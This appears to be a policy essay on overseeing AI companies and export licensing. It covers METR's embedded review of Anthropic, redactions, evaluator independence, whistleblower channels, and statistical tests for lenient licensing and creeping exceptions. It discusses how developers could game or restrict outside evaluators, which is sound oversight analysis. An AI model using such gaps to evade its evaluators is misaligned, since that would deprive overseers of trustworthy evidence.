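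A reviewer can mark each promise as met, partly met or not met. This is cheap and easy to follow, but the grade for a vague promise depends heavily on who gives it. The company can instead translate its promises into "controls", concrete measures that a reviewer can check. For instance, Homewood and colleagues imagined a promise that the argument for a model's safety will stay accurate after release. Its controls might include two named people who monitor the argument and a quarterly review of possible threats. The reviewer tests a random sample of controls and records yes or no for each. A reviewer can also score the maturity of the company's processes on a five-step scale, where the middle step is the usual target.

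Controls give the clearest answers, but the company or a firm it has hired writes them before the review begins. If the controls reflect a lenient reading of the company's promise, the reviewer will certify that reading. An overseer should ask to see the controls and compare them with the duty table.

Technology companies commonly advertise a security certificate while keeping the audit report confidential. Secrecy can make staff more candid with the reviewer, but outsiders then have little more than the company's word to rely on. Homewood and colleagues suggested that the reviewer write any public summary, to reduce bias. They also noted that auditors want to keep large clients, which can make their verdicts too generous, although auditors who depend on their reputation have some reason to be strict.

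Anthropic has provided for a review of this sort since version 2.0 of its RSP. In version 2.2, it promised to commission one from an outside party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The clause didn't specify who would conduct the review, what they could see, how they would grade compliance, or whether the results would be published. Because the review covered only procedure, a reviewer could have caught evaluations that finished three days late, as Anthropic did in its own first-year review, but could not have questioned a finding that a model was below a threshold if the right people had signed it on time.

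### What staff can report

Employees know about shortcuts that are never written down. Homewood and colleagues cited research in which staff told auditors about problems they had not shared with senior management. But staff may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. In an AI company, where a successful release can raise the value of everyone's shares, a whole team may prefer not to examine problems too closely. Anonymous surveys and private interviews help, as does a clear statement from management of what employees may tell a reviewer.

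Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has an internal channel for reporting possible noncompliance. Under version 2.2, employees could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the company would protect them from retaliation, and complaints about the Officer could go to the board. Most reports would therefore go first to the person who runs the policy, whose interpretation of it may be the problem. Outsiders would learn of the reports only if Anthropic chose to disclose them.

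Under California's SB 53, employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report their employer to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the act, for example by not following its published framework. The employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test lacks these protections and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

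All of these channels depend on someone thinking that something is wrong and reporting it. An official who joins the Export Office in its fourth year will regard a 97% approval rate as normal. An interviewer can instead ask longer-serving staff which recent approvals they would have refused three years earlier.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangements with METR, which changed considerably during 2026, are the most detailed public example of what an outside reviewer can and cannot obtain from an AI company.

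At first METR worked mainly from documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the company's evidence did not support the conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since. It noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report.

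The terms of such reviews could be restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report using only the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage, though it made no redactions.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see that information and share evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace in Anthropic's offices,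 company equipment and access to internal tools.

METR used this access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models.

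*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, though METR received more than it had expected, including scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic did not offer them. METR mostly studied Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR used that right. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.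 Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The access still revealed something the public could not have found alone. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. An overseer with only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two, which matters because the company's threshold for automated research depends partly on that factor.

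METR's right to disclose redactions is worth copying because readers at least know where the gaps are, but it does not let anyone else check the work. On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne's argument is stronger, because Anthropic's stated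 worry is that competitors would benefit, and a confidential copy would help them only if it leaked.

Leaks are a real concern, though, because every outside body that holds a company's secrets gives attackers another target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

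### Independence and payment

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered the title's question with a flat no. The blogger was writing in September, after Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges made several objections:

- METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside.
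- METR has about 35 employees, of whom only some evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth a great deal of money.
- Some of METR's recent funding came through a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

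METR's conduct weakens some of these objections. It publicly called the evidence in the February report inadequate, and in November it disagreed with the company about whether the company's models might already have crossed the research threshold, so it does not simply approve what it sees. Its financial dependence is also easy to exaggerate, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could presumably buy some tokens itself. But outsiders cannot tell whether METR has been gentler on points that never became public. The objections about staff numbers and revocable access are harder to answer, because they would hold even if METR's staff were entirely impartial. After an earlier review in 2025, METR conceded that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

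Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the question of payment more sharply. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test its safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly, and Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, a standard Accenture does not obviously meet.

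Anthropic replied that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet. That explains why Anthropic is paying for now, but it does not make the arrangement independent. Much of the problem would go away if all the large developers paid into a pool and someone else chose the evaluator. Stanciuc also pointed out that no standards yet specified what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so each company can negotiate its own terms.

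*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compared current AI assessments with auditing practices in older industries and found that even the best assessments lacked features that are standard in those industries. It proposed four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period up to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Labelling audits by level would at least stop a company from presenting a light review as a thorough one. But auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of verification is ahead of the science, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute.

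### Giving everyone the same case

Banking supervisors have found a way to compare judgments even when nobody agrees on the right answer. International rules require a bank to fund part of its assets with its owners' money, known as capital, and to hold more capital against riskier assets. Many large banks estimate the risks with their own models. Low estimates save them money, so they have a reason to judge their borrowers safe, much as an AI company has a reason to judge its model below a threshold. Supervisors cannot tell from the total figures whether a bank has underestimated its risks, because a bank with low estimates may really have safer borrowers.

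The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the rules, asked banks to assess identical assets, so that differences in their holdings could not explain differences in their estimates. *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) compared the estimates that 32 banks gave for the same governments, banks and large companies. The banks mostly agreed on how the borrowers ranked by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank reporting capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the differences could move that figure by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although 22 of the 32 banks were within one point.

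A separate exercise that year covered portfolios of traded assets. The capital requirement for a single portfolio ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million, partly because some national supervisors applied larger safety multipliers than others.

An overseer can use a wide spread in the estimates to decide which banks to question first, but the spread does not prove that the bank with the lowest estimate is lenient. Large companies and governments rarely default, so banks have little data on them, and two careful banks can reach different estimates.

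The same method would also work for export licensing. Suppose three partner countries have all adopted the furnace rule. An overseer sends each the same set of invented applications, which differ from one another in only one or two facts.

| Buyer in the mock application | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of hospital equipment | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Army workshop | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
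| Private firm making missile casings under contract | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |
| The same private firm, with an order marked urgent | Refuses | Approves as an exception | Approves |

Countries B and C both approve more applications than A. C seems to have decided that "military use" means use by the armed forces. B interprets the phrase as A does but approves applications it would otherwise refuse when the buyer claims to be in a hurry. The overseer can see this without access to internal memos. A real exercise would need several applications of each type, decided by different officials, to rule out chance.

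Officials who know they are being tested may apply the rules more strictly than usual. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, avoided this by testing in secret. Its investigators invented companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material (*Nuclear Security*, 2007). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a licence within 28 days without visiting the company. Maryland officials, who handle such licences in their state, said they would inspect the site first, and the investigators withdrew. Secret tests need an overseer with legal authority over the licensing office, and a treaty partner rarely has that authority.

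For AI companies, the test case would be a file on an imaginary model, containing its test results, a staff survey and incident records. Each company would decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold and explain why. The overseer should first give all the companies the same threshold clause, because otherwise it couldn't separate differences between their frameworks from differences in how they interpret them. Difficult cases would be the most informative. For example, a file might use METR's estimate for Anthropic and describe a company whose benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. The companies would decide whether that counted as a doubling of the pace of progress.

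Such an exercise would also avoid part of Cotra's difficulty, since companies can be compared before anyone knows the correct answer. It would expose few secrets, because the model is invented. A company could still refuse to take part or give the file to its most cautious staff, so a regulator might have to require participation and ask for the names of the people who normally make the decision.

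If every company becomes more lenient at the same rate, their answers will stay close together, so comparing them won't reveal the change. To detect it, the overseer can keep some files unpublished and send them out again two or three years later with the names and surface details changed. If an Export Office refuses eight of 20 mock applications in its first year but only one of the same 20 in its fourth, safer buyers can't explain the difference.

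## Reading licence decisions for signs of leniency

Mock applications hold the facts of a case fixed, but few overseers can make an export office assess them. Most have to work with real decisions, where the goods, the buyers and the rules can all change from year to year. If the approval rate rises, officials may have become more lenient, buyers may be safer, or the government may have relaxed the rule. To tell these apart, an overseer has to know how officials reach a decision and what they record in the process.

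### How the United States decides a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets out the American licensing procedure for dual-use goods. An exporter files an application that names the goods, the buyer and the intended use. Within nine days of registering it, the bureau checks the classification of the goods and asks for any missing information. It then decides the case itself or refers it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, but each can tell the bureau to handle certain types of application without its review.

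A department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the law behind them. If it misses the deadline, the bureau treats it as having no objection.

When departments disagree about a licence, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that still objects has five days to appeal to a higher committee, which decides by majority vote. An official in a Senate-confirmed post must make that appeal. The head of the department must make the next one, to a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and the final appeal goes to the President. Because objecting takes more work than agreeing at every stage, a department with mild doubts about an ordinary sale has good reason to let it through.

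The bureau has 90 days to resolve an application or pass it to the President. This period can be paused while officials carry out a pre-licence check to establish whether the buyer is real and reliable. The bureau can return an application without action if it cannot fix serious gaps in the paperwork. A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties described in the application, and may carry conditions. After shipment, officials can make an end-use check to see whether the buyer is using the goods as promised.

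| Step | Where discretion enters | Data it leaves | Possible sign of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Review standard** | How strong a case the exporter must make | The rule and staff guidance | Approvals despite a presumption of denial, with no special reason on file |
| **Department review** | Whether to object; which types of case to skip | Recommendations, dates, reasons for denial | Fewer objections, more missed deadlines, more types skipped |
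| **Disagreements** | Whether the chair sides with the objectors; whether they appeal | Chair's decisions, appeals, votes | The chair overrules objections more often |
| **Conditions** | What limits to set on quantity, use or resale | The licence; the exporter's reports | Officials drop conditions they used to set |
| **Checks on buyers** | Whom to visit; how to treat a failed visit | Requests, visits, findings | Fewer visits per licence; approvals after failed checks |
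| **Outcome** | Whether to refuse or return a weak application | Counts, values, dates | Approvals rise for similar goods and buyers |

The "presumption of denial" in the first row means that officials refuse a licence unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case" review, they start with no such assumption.

Most licensing data are confidential. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department must give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committee on request, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, who made such a request with Senator Elizabeth Warren. The committee can then publish the information if it finds that secrecy would harm the national interest. The best-known release of this kind consisted mainly of licence outcomes, and it shows that outcomes reveal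 little about leniency without the other licensing data.

### The licences for suppliers of Huawei and SMIC

Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and SMIC is China's largest chipmaker. Both are on the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, so firms need a licence to supply them with covered goods. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on those licences. Freifeld and Alper reported the totals in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) gave the period they covered, 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021.

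| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| **Licences approved** | 113 | 188 |
| **Value** | $61 billion | Nearly $42 billion |
| **Share of applications approved** | 69% | Just over 90% |
| **Average value of a licence** | About $540 million | About $220 million |

Critics took the low number of denials as evidence of leniency. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024), the committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, pointed out that the bureau had denied fewer than 1% of the SMIC licences. A committee press release similarly complained that the policy for Huawei denied "few, if any, licenses". The Commerce Department objected that the numbers covered "an arbitrary snapshot in time" and could mislead industry, according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses*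 (2021).

The department had a point. The period lasted 162 days, 72 of them under President Trump and 90 under President Biden, and the bureau added SMIC to the list only in December 2020, more than a month after the period began. The committee published one total for each company, with no earlier figures for comparison. The figures therefore show that blacklisting did not stop the trade, but not whether officials had become more lenient. The department's reply would have been more persuasive if it had published the figures it already held for other periods.

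The figures also show why an overseer should ask for every outcome. If the bureau approved about 90% of the SMIC applications and denied fewer than 1%, roughly 9% ended some other way, and the bureau probably returned many of those to the exporter without action. A weak application returned this way has failed but does not count as a denial, so the critics' denial rate of under 1% makes the bureau look more lenient than the 90% approval rate does.

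McCaul's stronger argument was about the restriction's wording. For SMIC, the bureau had limited its strictest treatment to tools "uniquely capable" of making the most advanced chips, those at 10 nanometres and below. A machine that can also make older chips arguably doesn't meet that description. McCaul had warned that this could leave few restrictions on SMIC, if any. If he was right, officials could have approved nearly everything while applying the rule exactly as written, and the remedy would be to rewrite the rule.

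*BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*, a later release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put the denial rate at 8%. This release covered a different group of blacklisted companies from the earlier one, so the rate doesn't show that officials had become stricter. To compare the two periods fairly, an overseer would need to know the type of goods, the buyer and the departments' recommendations for each application.

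### When each country licenses its own exporters

Comparison is harder still when several governments apply the same rule. Cocom was the Cold War group through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. From 1949 to 1994 its members agreed on common lists of restricted goods, but each licensed its own exporters. A country that approved a doubtful sale kept all the profit, while the danger fell on every member. Each therefore had a reason to apply the lists leniently and to suspect the others of doing the same.

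The worst scandal began in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controls. Cocom's rules prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine described a simpler, permitted model in its licence application, and Japan's trade ministry approved the application. In 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal, reported the sale to Cocom. The ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and acted only in 1987, after the United States pressed it to.

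The exporter's false description was secret cheating, not erosion of the commitment. The ministry's conduct is harder to classify, since it twice accepted the exporter's description of a machine it could have examined. Approval rates would not have exposed this, because a licence granted on a false description counts the same as any other. An overseer should sample approved files and check what each exporter actually shipped.

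### AI chips for China

In 2026 the United States changed its rules for licensing AI chip sales to China and, according to press reports, its licensing practice. The dispute centres on Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the company's main products but still powerful. Until January, officials reviewed applications to sell it to China under a presumption of denial.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow the sales in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. On 15 January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, the exporter must certify that the exports will not delay American orders and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what the maker has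 shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely and that an independent American laboratory will test samples before export.

That was a formal revision, so approval rates before and after January cannot be compared directly, because officials were applying different standards. The number of applications is not comparable either. The bureau predicted about 100 more a year, since exporters are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal.

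In November the House committee released licensing records for the chips. According to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), by 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) collected the reactions. The analyst Stacy Rasgon thought that approving about one chip in four was "not that many". Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it astonishing that over 30% had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and doubted that anyone had seriously reviewed the risk. But the Pentagon listed some of those buyers only after their licences were approved, so an overseer should compare each approval with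 the list in force that day.

Several facts would help to separate a change in practice from the change in the rule:

- **The date of each decision.** Any approval between the announcement and 15 January still fell under the presumption of denial, so the new rule cannot explain it.
- **The buyer's location.** The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau. An approval for a Chinese firm's data centre in, say, Malaysia would need a special reason.
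- **The limit on shipments.** EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed AMD licences for two subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies and for the ride-hailing firm DiDi, at 75,000 chips each. To ship all 225,000, AMD would need to have shipped at least 450,000 of the same chip to American customers, which its sales records would show.
- **The quantities.** The same list gives exactly 75,000 chips in seven separate entries. That looks more like a standard ceiling than seven individual judgments, although a ceiling could also be a deliberate way to limit risk.
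- **The risk assessment.** The committee found that every application rated the danger of diversion to another user as "low". Nvidia's applications also named two firms that *The New York Times* later reported had empty offices. The records should show whether officials accepted the rating or sent someone to look.

The most direct evidence of changed practice comes from unnamed officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relayed a report by *The Information* that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of the three sources also said that he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. The bureau says that several agencies are consulted on its decisions. Both accounts can be true, because the bureau prevails under the procedure unless the objecting departments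 appeal. The departments' recommendations would largely show whether the review had weakened. If Defense objected to a large share of the applications and the objections rarely changed the outcome, the review had become weaker in a way that the January rule does not explain.

Delivery figures are a poor substitute for licence decisions as a sign of leniency. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. Nvidia later stopped shipping the chips to China. But China was also holding back import permits, so few chips would have arrived no matter how freely the US approved exports.

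On 16 November the Commerce Department changed the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia computing power in third countries. An overseer should start a new series of figures from that date, as with 15 January.

### Telling a real rise from chance

Even when the rules stay the same, approval rates vary from one quarter to the next because the applications differ. Suppose an export office normally approves 60% of applications and makes 50 decisions a quarter. The standard error measures how far a quarter's rate typically strays from 60% by chance. It is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 6.9 percentage points. A quarter with a 75% approval rate is 15 points above the baseline, or about 2.2 standard errors.

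If nothing has changed, the office will reach 75% or more only about once in 75 quarters. One such quarter is a good reason to read the files, but it is weak evidence of leniency on its own, because an overseer who checks a steady office every quarter for ten years has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

The test is also bad at detecting small changes. If officials become slightly more lenient and the true rate rises permanently to 67%, it will take an average of almost nine quarters for a quarterly rate to reach 75%.

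A cumulative-sum chart detects such shifts sooner by adding up small excesses. Each quarter, the overseer subtracts the baseline and a small allowance for chance variation from the approval rate, then adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the overseer resets it to zero. The allowance is usually half the shift the overseer wants to detect. For a rise from 60% to 67%, it is 3.5 points, so the overseer subtracts 63.5 from each quarter's rate.

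Say the next five quarters come in at 66%, 70%, 64%, 72% and 68%. All are below 75%, but the running total rises to 2.5, 9, 9.5, 18 and 22.5. With the alarm set at 21, it goes off in the fifth quarter. The chart also suggests when the change began, because the total was last at zero just before the first of these quarters. The overseer can then look for a new manager or memo around that time.

The level of the alarm involves a trade-off. These averages are approximate:

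| Alarm rule | Time to catch a lasting rise to 67% | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **A single quarter at 75% or more** | 9 quarters | 19 years |
| **Running total reaches 14** | 4 to 5 quarters | 10 years |
| **Running total reaches 21** | 6 quarters | 30 years |
| **Running total reaches 28** | 8 quarters | 90 years |

With the alarm at 21, the chart beats the single-quarter test on both counts. One chart would give a false alarm about every thirty years, so an overseer who keeps separate charts for 20 types of goods should expect one about every year and a half. With the alarm at 14, the 20 charts together would give one every six months. Each false alarm means pulling dozens of files and questioning officials who have done nothing wrong. After several, the overseer may stop taking alarms seriously, or officials may start refusing sound applications to keep their numbers down.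 It makes sense to set the alarm low where one bad licence could do great harm, and higher elsewhere.

Two assumptions can make all these figures too optimistic. The first is that the baseline is correct. If the overseer estimates it from one year of 200 decisions, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, as large as the allowance. If the true rate had been 63.5% all along, an alarm set at 21 would go off every four or five years even if the office had not changed.

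The other assumption is that officials decide each case separately. If the 50 decisions come from ten exporters who each filed five near-identical applications, and officials decided each batch together, the office made only ten independent judgments. The standard error is then about 15 points, and a quarterly rate of 75% is unremarkable. The 21 H200 applications may well have this problem, since most of them raised the same question about the same few chips.

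### When the total misleads

An overall approval rate can fall while officials become more lenient. Suppose the Export Office sorts applications by risk and produces these results:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk applications approved** | 72 of 80 (90%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| **High-risk applications approved** | 2 of 20 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| **All applications approved** | 74 of 100 (74%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

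The Office became more generous to both groups, but its overall approval rate fell by 12 points. This happened only because high-risk applications, which it still mostly refuses, grew from a fifth of the caseload to half. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A minister could truthfully tell parliament that the approval rate had dropped, even though the Office had become more lenient.

The overseer can correct for a change in the mix of cases by applying the later approval rates to the earlier mix. With 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk applications, the later rates would give an overall approval rate of about 81%, up from 74%. The number of high-risk approvals also matters, and it rose from two to 15. Chance could still explain the difference, since the earlier mix included only 20 high-risk cases. If the Office had not changed how it treated high-risk cases, a gap at least this large would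 appear about 7% of the time.

The correction works only if the risk labels mean the same thing in both years. Officials who want to approve a sale can label it low-risk, and the corrected comparison then won't show the leniency. Sorting the Nvidia and AMD applications by their own ratings would have put them all in the low-risk group. The overseer should sort a sample independently, using facts such as who owns the buyer and the type of goods.

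Firms that stop applying distort the approval rate as well. If the Office approves 60 applications out of 100 and 30 of the firms it would have refused give up, it will approve 60 out of 70. The rate rises from 60% to 86% although officials are applying the same standard. A rise in applications can hide real leniency. Once exporters hear that the Office has relaxed its standard, they submit doubtful applications they would previously have held back, and the Office might approve 90 out of 150, which is still 60%. An overseer should therefore track the number of applications and who is applying, and ask some regular exporters what they have decided not to apply for.

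Counting licences also gives small and huge orders equal weight. An office that approves 49 orders worth $1 million each and refuses one worth $951 million has approved 98% of applications but only 5% of the value. In the 2021 figures, SMIC's suppliers received 62% of the licences but only about 41% of the licensed value. Value is an imperfect measure of danger, though, because a cheap component may be what a missile programme lacks. For AI chips, computing power is probably a better measure than either the number of licences or their value.

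Approval rates can differ widely depending on whether they count applications or chips, as the H200 records show. The Associated Press described the approved and requested totals as covering the same 21 applications. If the bureau approved each application at least in part, it approved 100% of applications but only about 26% of the chips requested. Rasgon's "one out of every four" also depends on how many chips the companies chose to request. If they had requested twice as many and received the same number, the approved share would have been only about 13%, making the bureau look stricter.

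## Auditing exceptions and waivers

An approval rate covers only the sales that need a licence. If the Export Office declares every order from an established customer urgent, those sales drop out of the licensing figures. The approval rate may even fall, because the easy cases are no longer counted. An overseer therefore has to audit exceptions separately, starting from a register of every exception in force.

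### What a register should hold

| Field | A useful entry | An entry that should worry an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | Licence before export, with its row in the duty table | "Export rules" |
| **Reason** | The buyer's only furnace burned out on 3 March | "Operational need" |
| **Scope** | One furnace for one named buyer | "Established customers" |
| **Approver** | The head of licensing, under the urgent-cases clause | "Management" |
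| **Substitute safeguard** | An inspector visits within 30 days of delivery | None |
| **Expiry** | 30 June | "Until further notice" |
| **Renewals** | None so far; each needs fresh reasons | Renews automatically |
| **Repair of the cause** | The buyer orders a spare furnace by December | Blank |

An exception with an expiry date lapses unless an official decides to continue it. If there is no date, the exception continues until an official decides to stop it, and officials rarely have a reason to raise the subject. The repair field shows whether a waiver allows time for a fix or has replaced it.

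### What to calculate from it

The number of exceptions is the easiest figure to obtain and the least useful. Suppose two countries have both adopted the furnace rule:

| | Country D | Country E |
|---|---|---|
| **Exceptions in force** | 12 | 3 |
| **Furnaces exported in the year** | 600 | 600 |
| **Furnaces exported under an exception** | 12 | 240 |
| **Share of exports excepted** | 2% | 40% |

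Each of D's exceptions covers one furnace, while E's cover all replacement orders, all established customers and all orders below a certain price. E's minister can truthfully say that E has a quarter as many exceptions as D, but the rule no longer applies to two-fifths of E's trade.

To calculate the share, the overseer divides the activity under exceptions by all the activity the rule would otherwise cover. A replacement order from an established customer falls under two of E's exceptions, but the overseer should count it only once. The overseer should also repeat the calculation for the riskiest cases alone. If 15 of D's 600 exported furnaces went to buyers with military links, and those 15 included all 12 exceptions, D excepted 2% of its exports but 80% of the riskiest ones.

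The median age of exceptions shows whether temporary ones have become permanent. The overseer should measure each exception's age from the day officials first granted it. If E's three exceptions are 3, 26 and 40 months old, the median is 26 months, but a register that resets ages at every yearly renewal can never show a median above 12 months. New exceptions also lower the median. If E grants four more this month, the median falls to less than a month even though the old exceptions remain, so the overseer should also record the age of the oldest exception.

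The renewal rate is the share of exceptions reaching their expiry date that officials renew. If the chance of renewal is the same each time, an exception granted for one year lasts on average 1 ÷ (1 − renewal rate) years. That is two years at a renewal rate of 50%, five at 80%, and 20 at 95%. The rate excludes exceptions without an expiry date, so an office could lower it by removing the dates. The overseer should count exceptions without an expiry date separately.

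### Methyl bromide: exemptions that shrank

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pumped into soil to kill pests before planting. It also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

The parties set the conditions in 1997. A use is critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and the users have no feasible alternative. Users must also keep their consumption and emissions as low as they can, and someone must be making a proper effort to develop substitutes and get them approved. This last condition serves the same purpose as the register's repair field.

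Growers applied to their own government, which nominated a tonnage for a particular crop and year. A committee of technical experts then reviewed the nomination and could recommend a smaller amount or none. Governments put forward many of the experts, so the committee was not entirely detached, but it did not answer to the growers. The parties made the final decision at their annual meeting and published the amounts. The United States was the largest user:

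| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes) | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **2005** | 9,553 | 37% |
| **2008** | 5,356 | 21% |
| **2011** | 2,055 | 8% |
| **2014** | 442 | 1.7% |
| **2016** | 235 | 0.9% |

The American exemptions ended after 2016. Californian strawberry growers had received one every year since 2005, so their renewal rate was 100% for more than a decade. An overseer looking only at that rate would have concluded that the exemption had nullified the ban, even though the total tonnage had fallen by 98%.

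In the first year of the supposed ban, the United States could use more than the 2004 limit of 30% of the baseline, although some of that amount was to come from existing stocks. The sociologist Brian Gareau argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the American government had put its strawberry industry's interests ahead of the treaty's purpose. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US government for allowing new production while companies held large stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the treaty parties' decisions on exemptions were not law that American courts could enforce. The yearly review still reduced the tonnage, but more slowly than the treaty's text implied.

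The treaty's exemption for methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or shortly before shipment never shrank in this way. It requires no yearly application and has no cap. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide and now far exceeds all critical uses. The lack of review only partly explains this, since some importing countries insist on fumigation and some pests are hard to kill any other way. But an overseer who audited only the critical-use register would have missed most of the methyl bromide still in use.

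### The Challenger launch constraint

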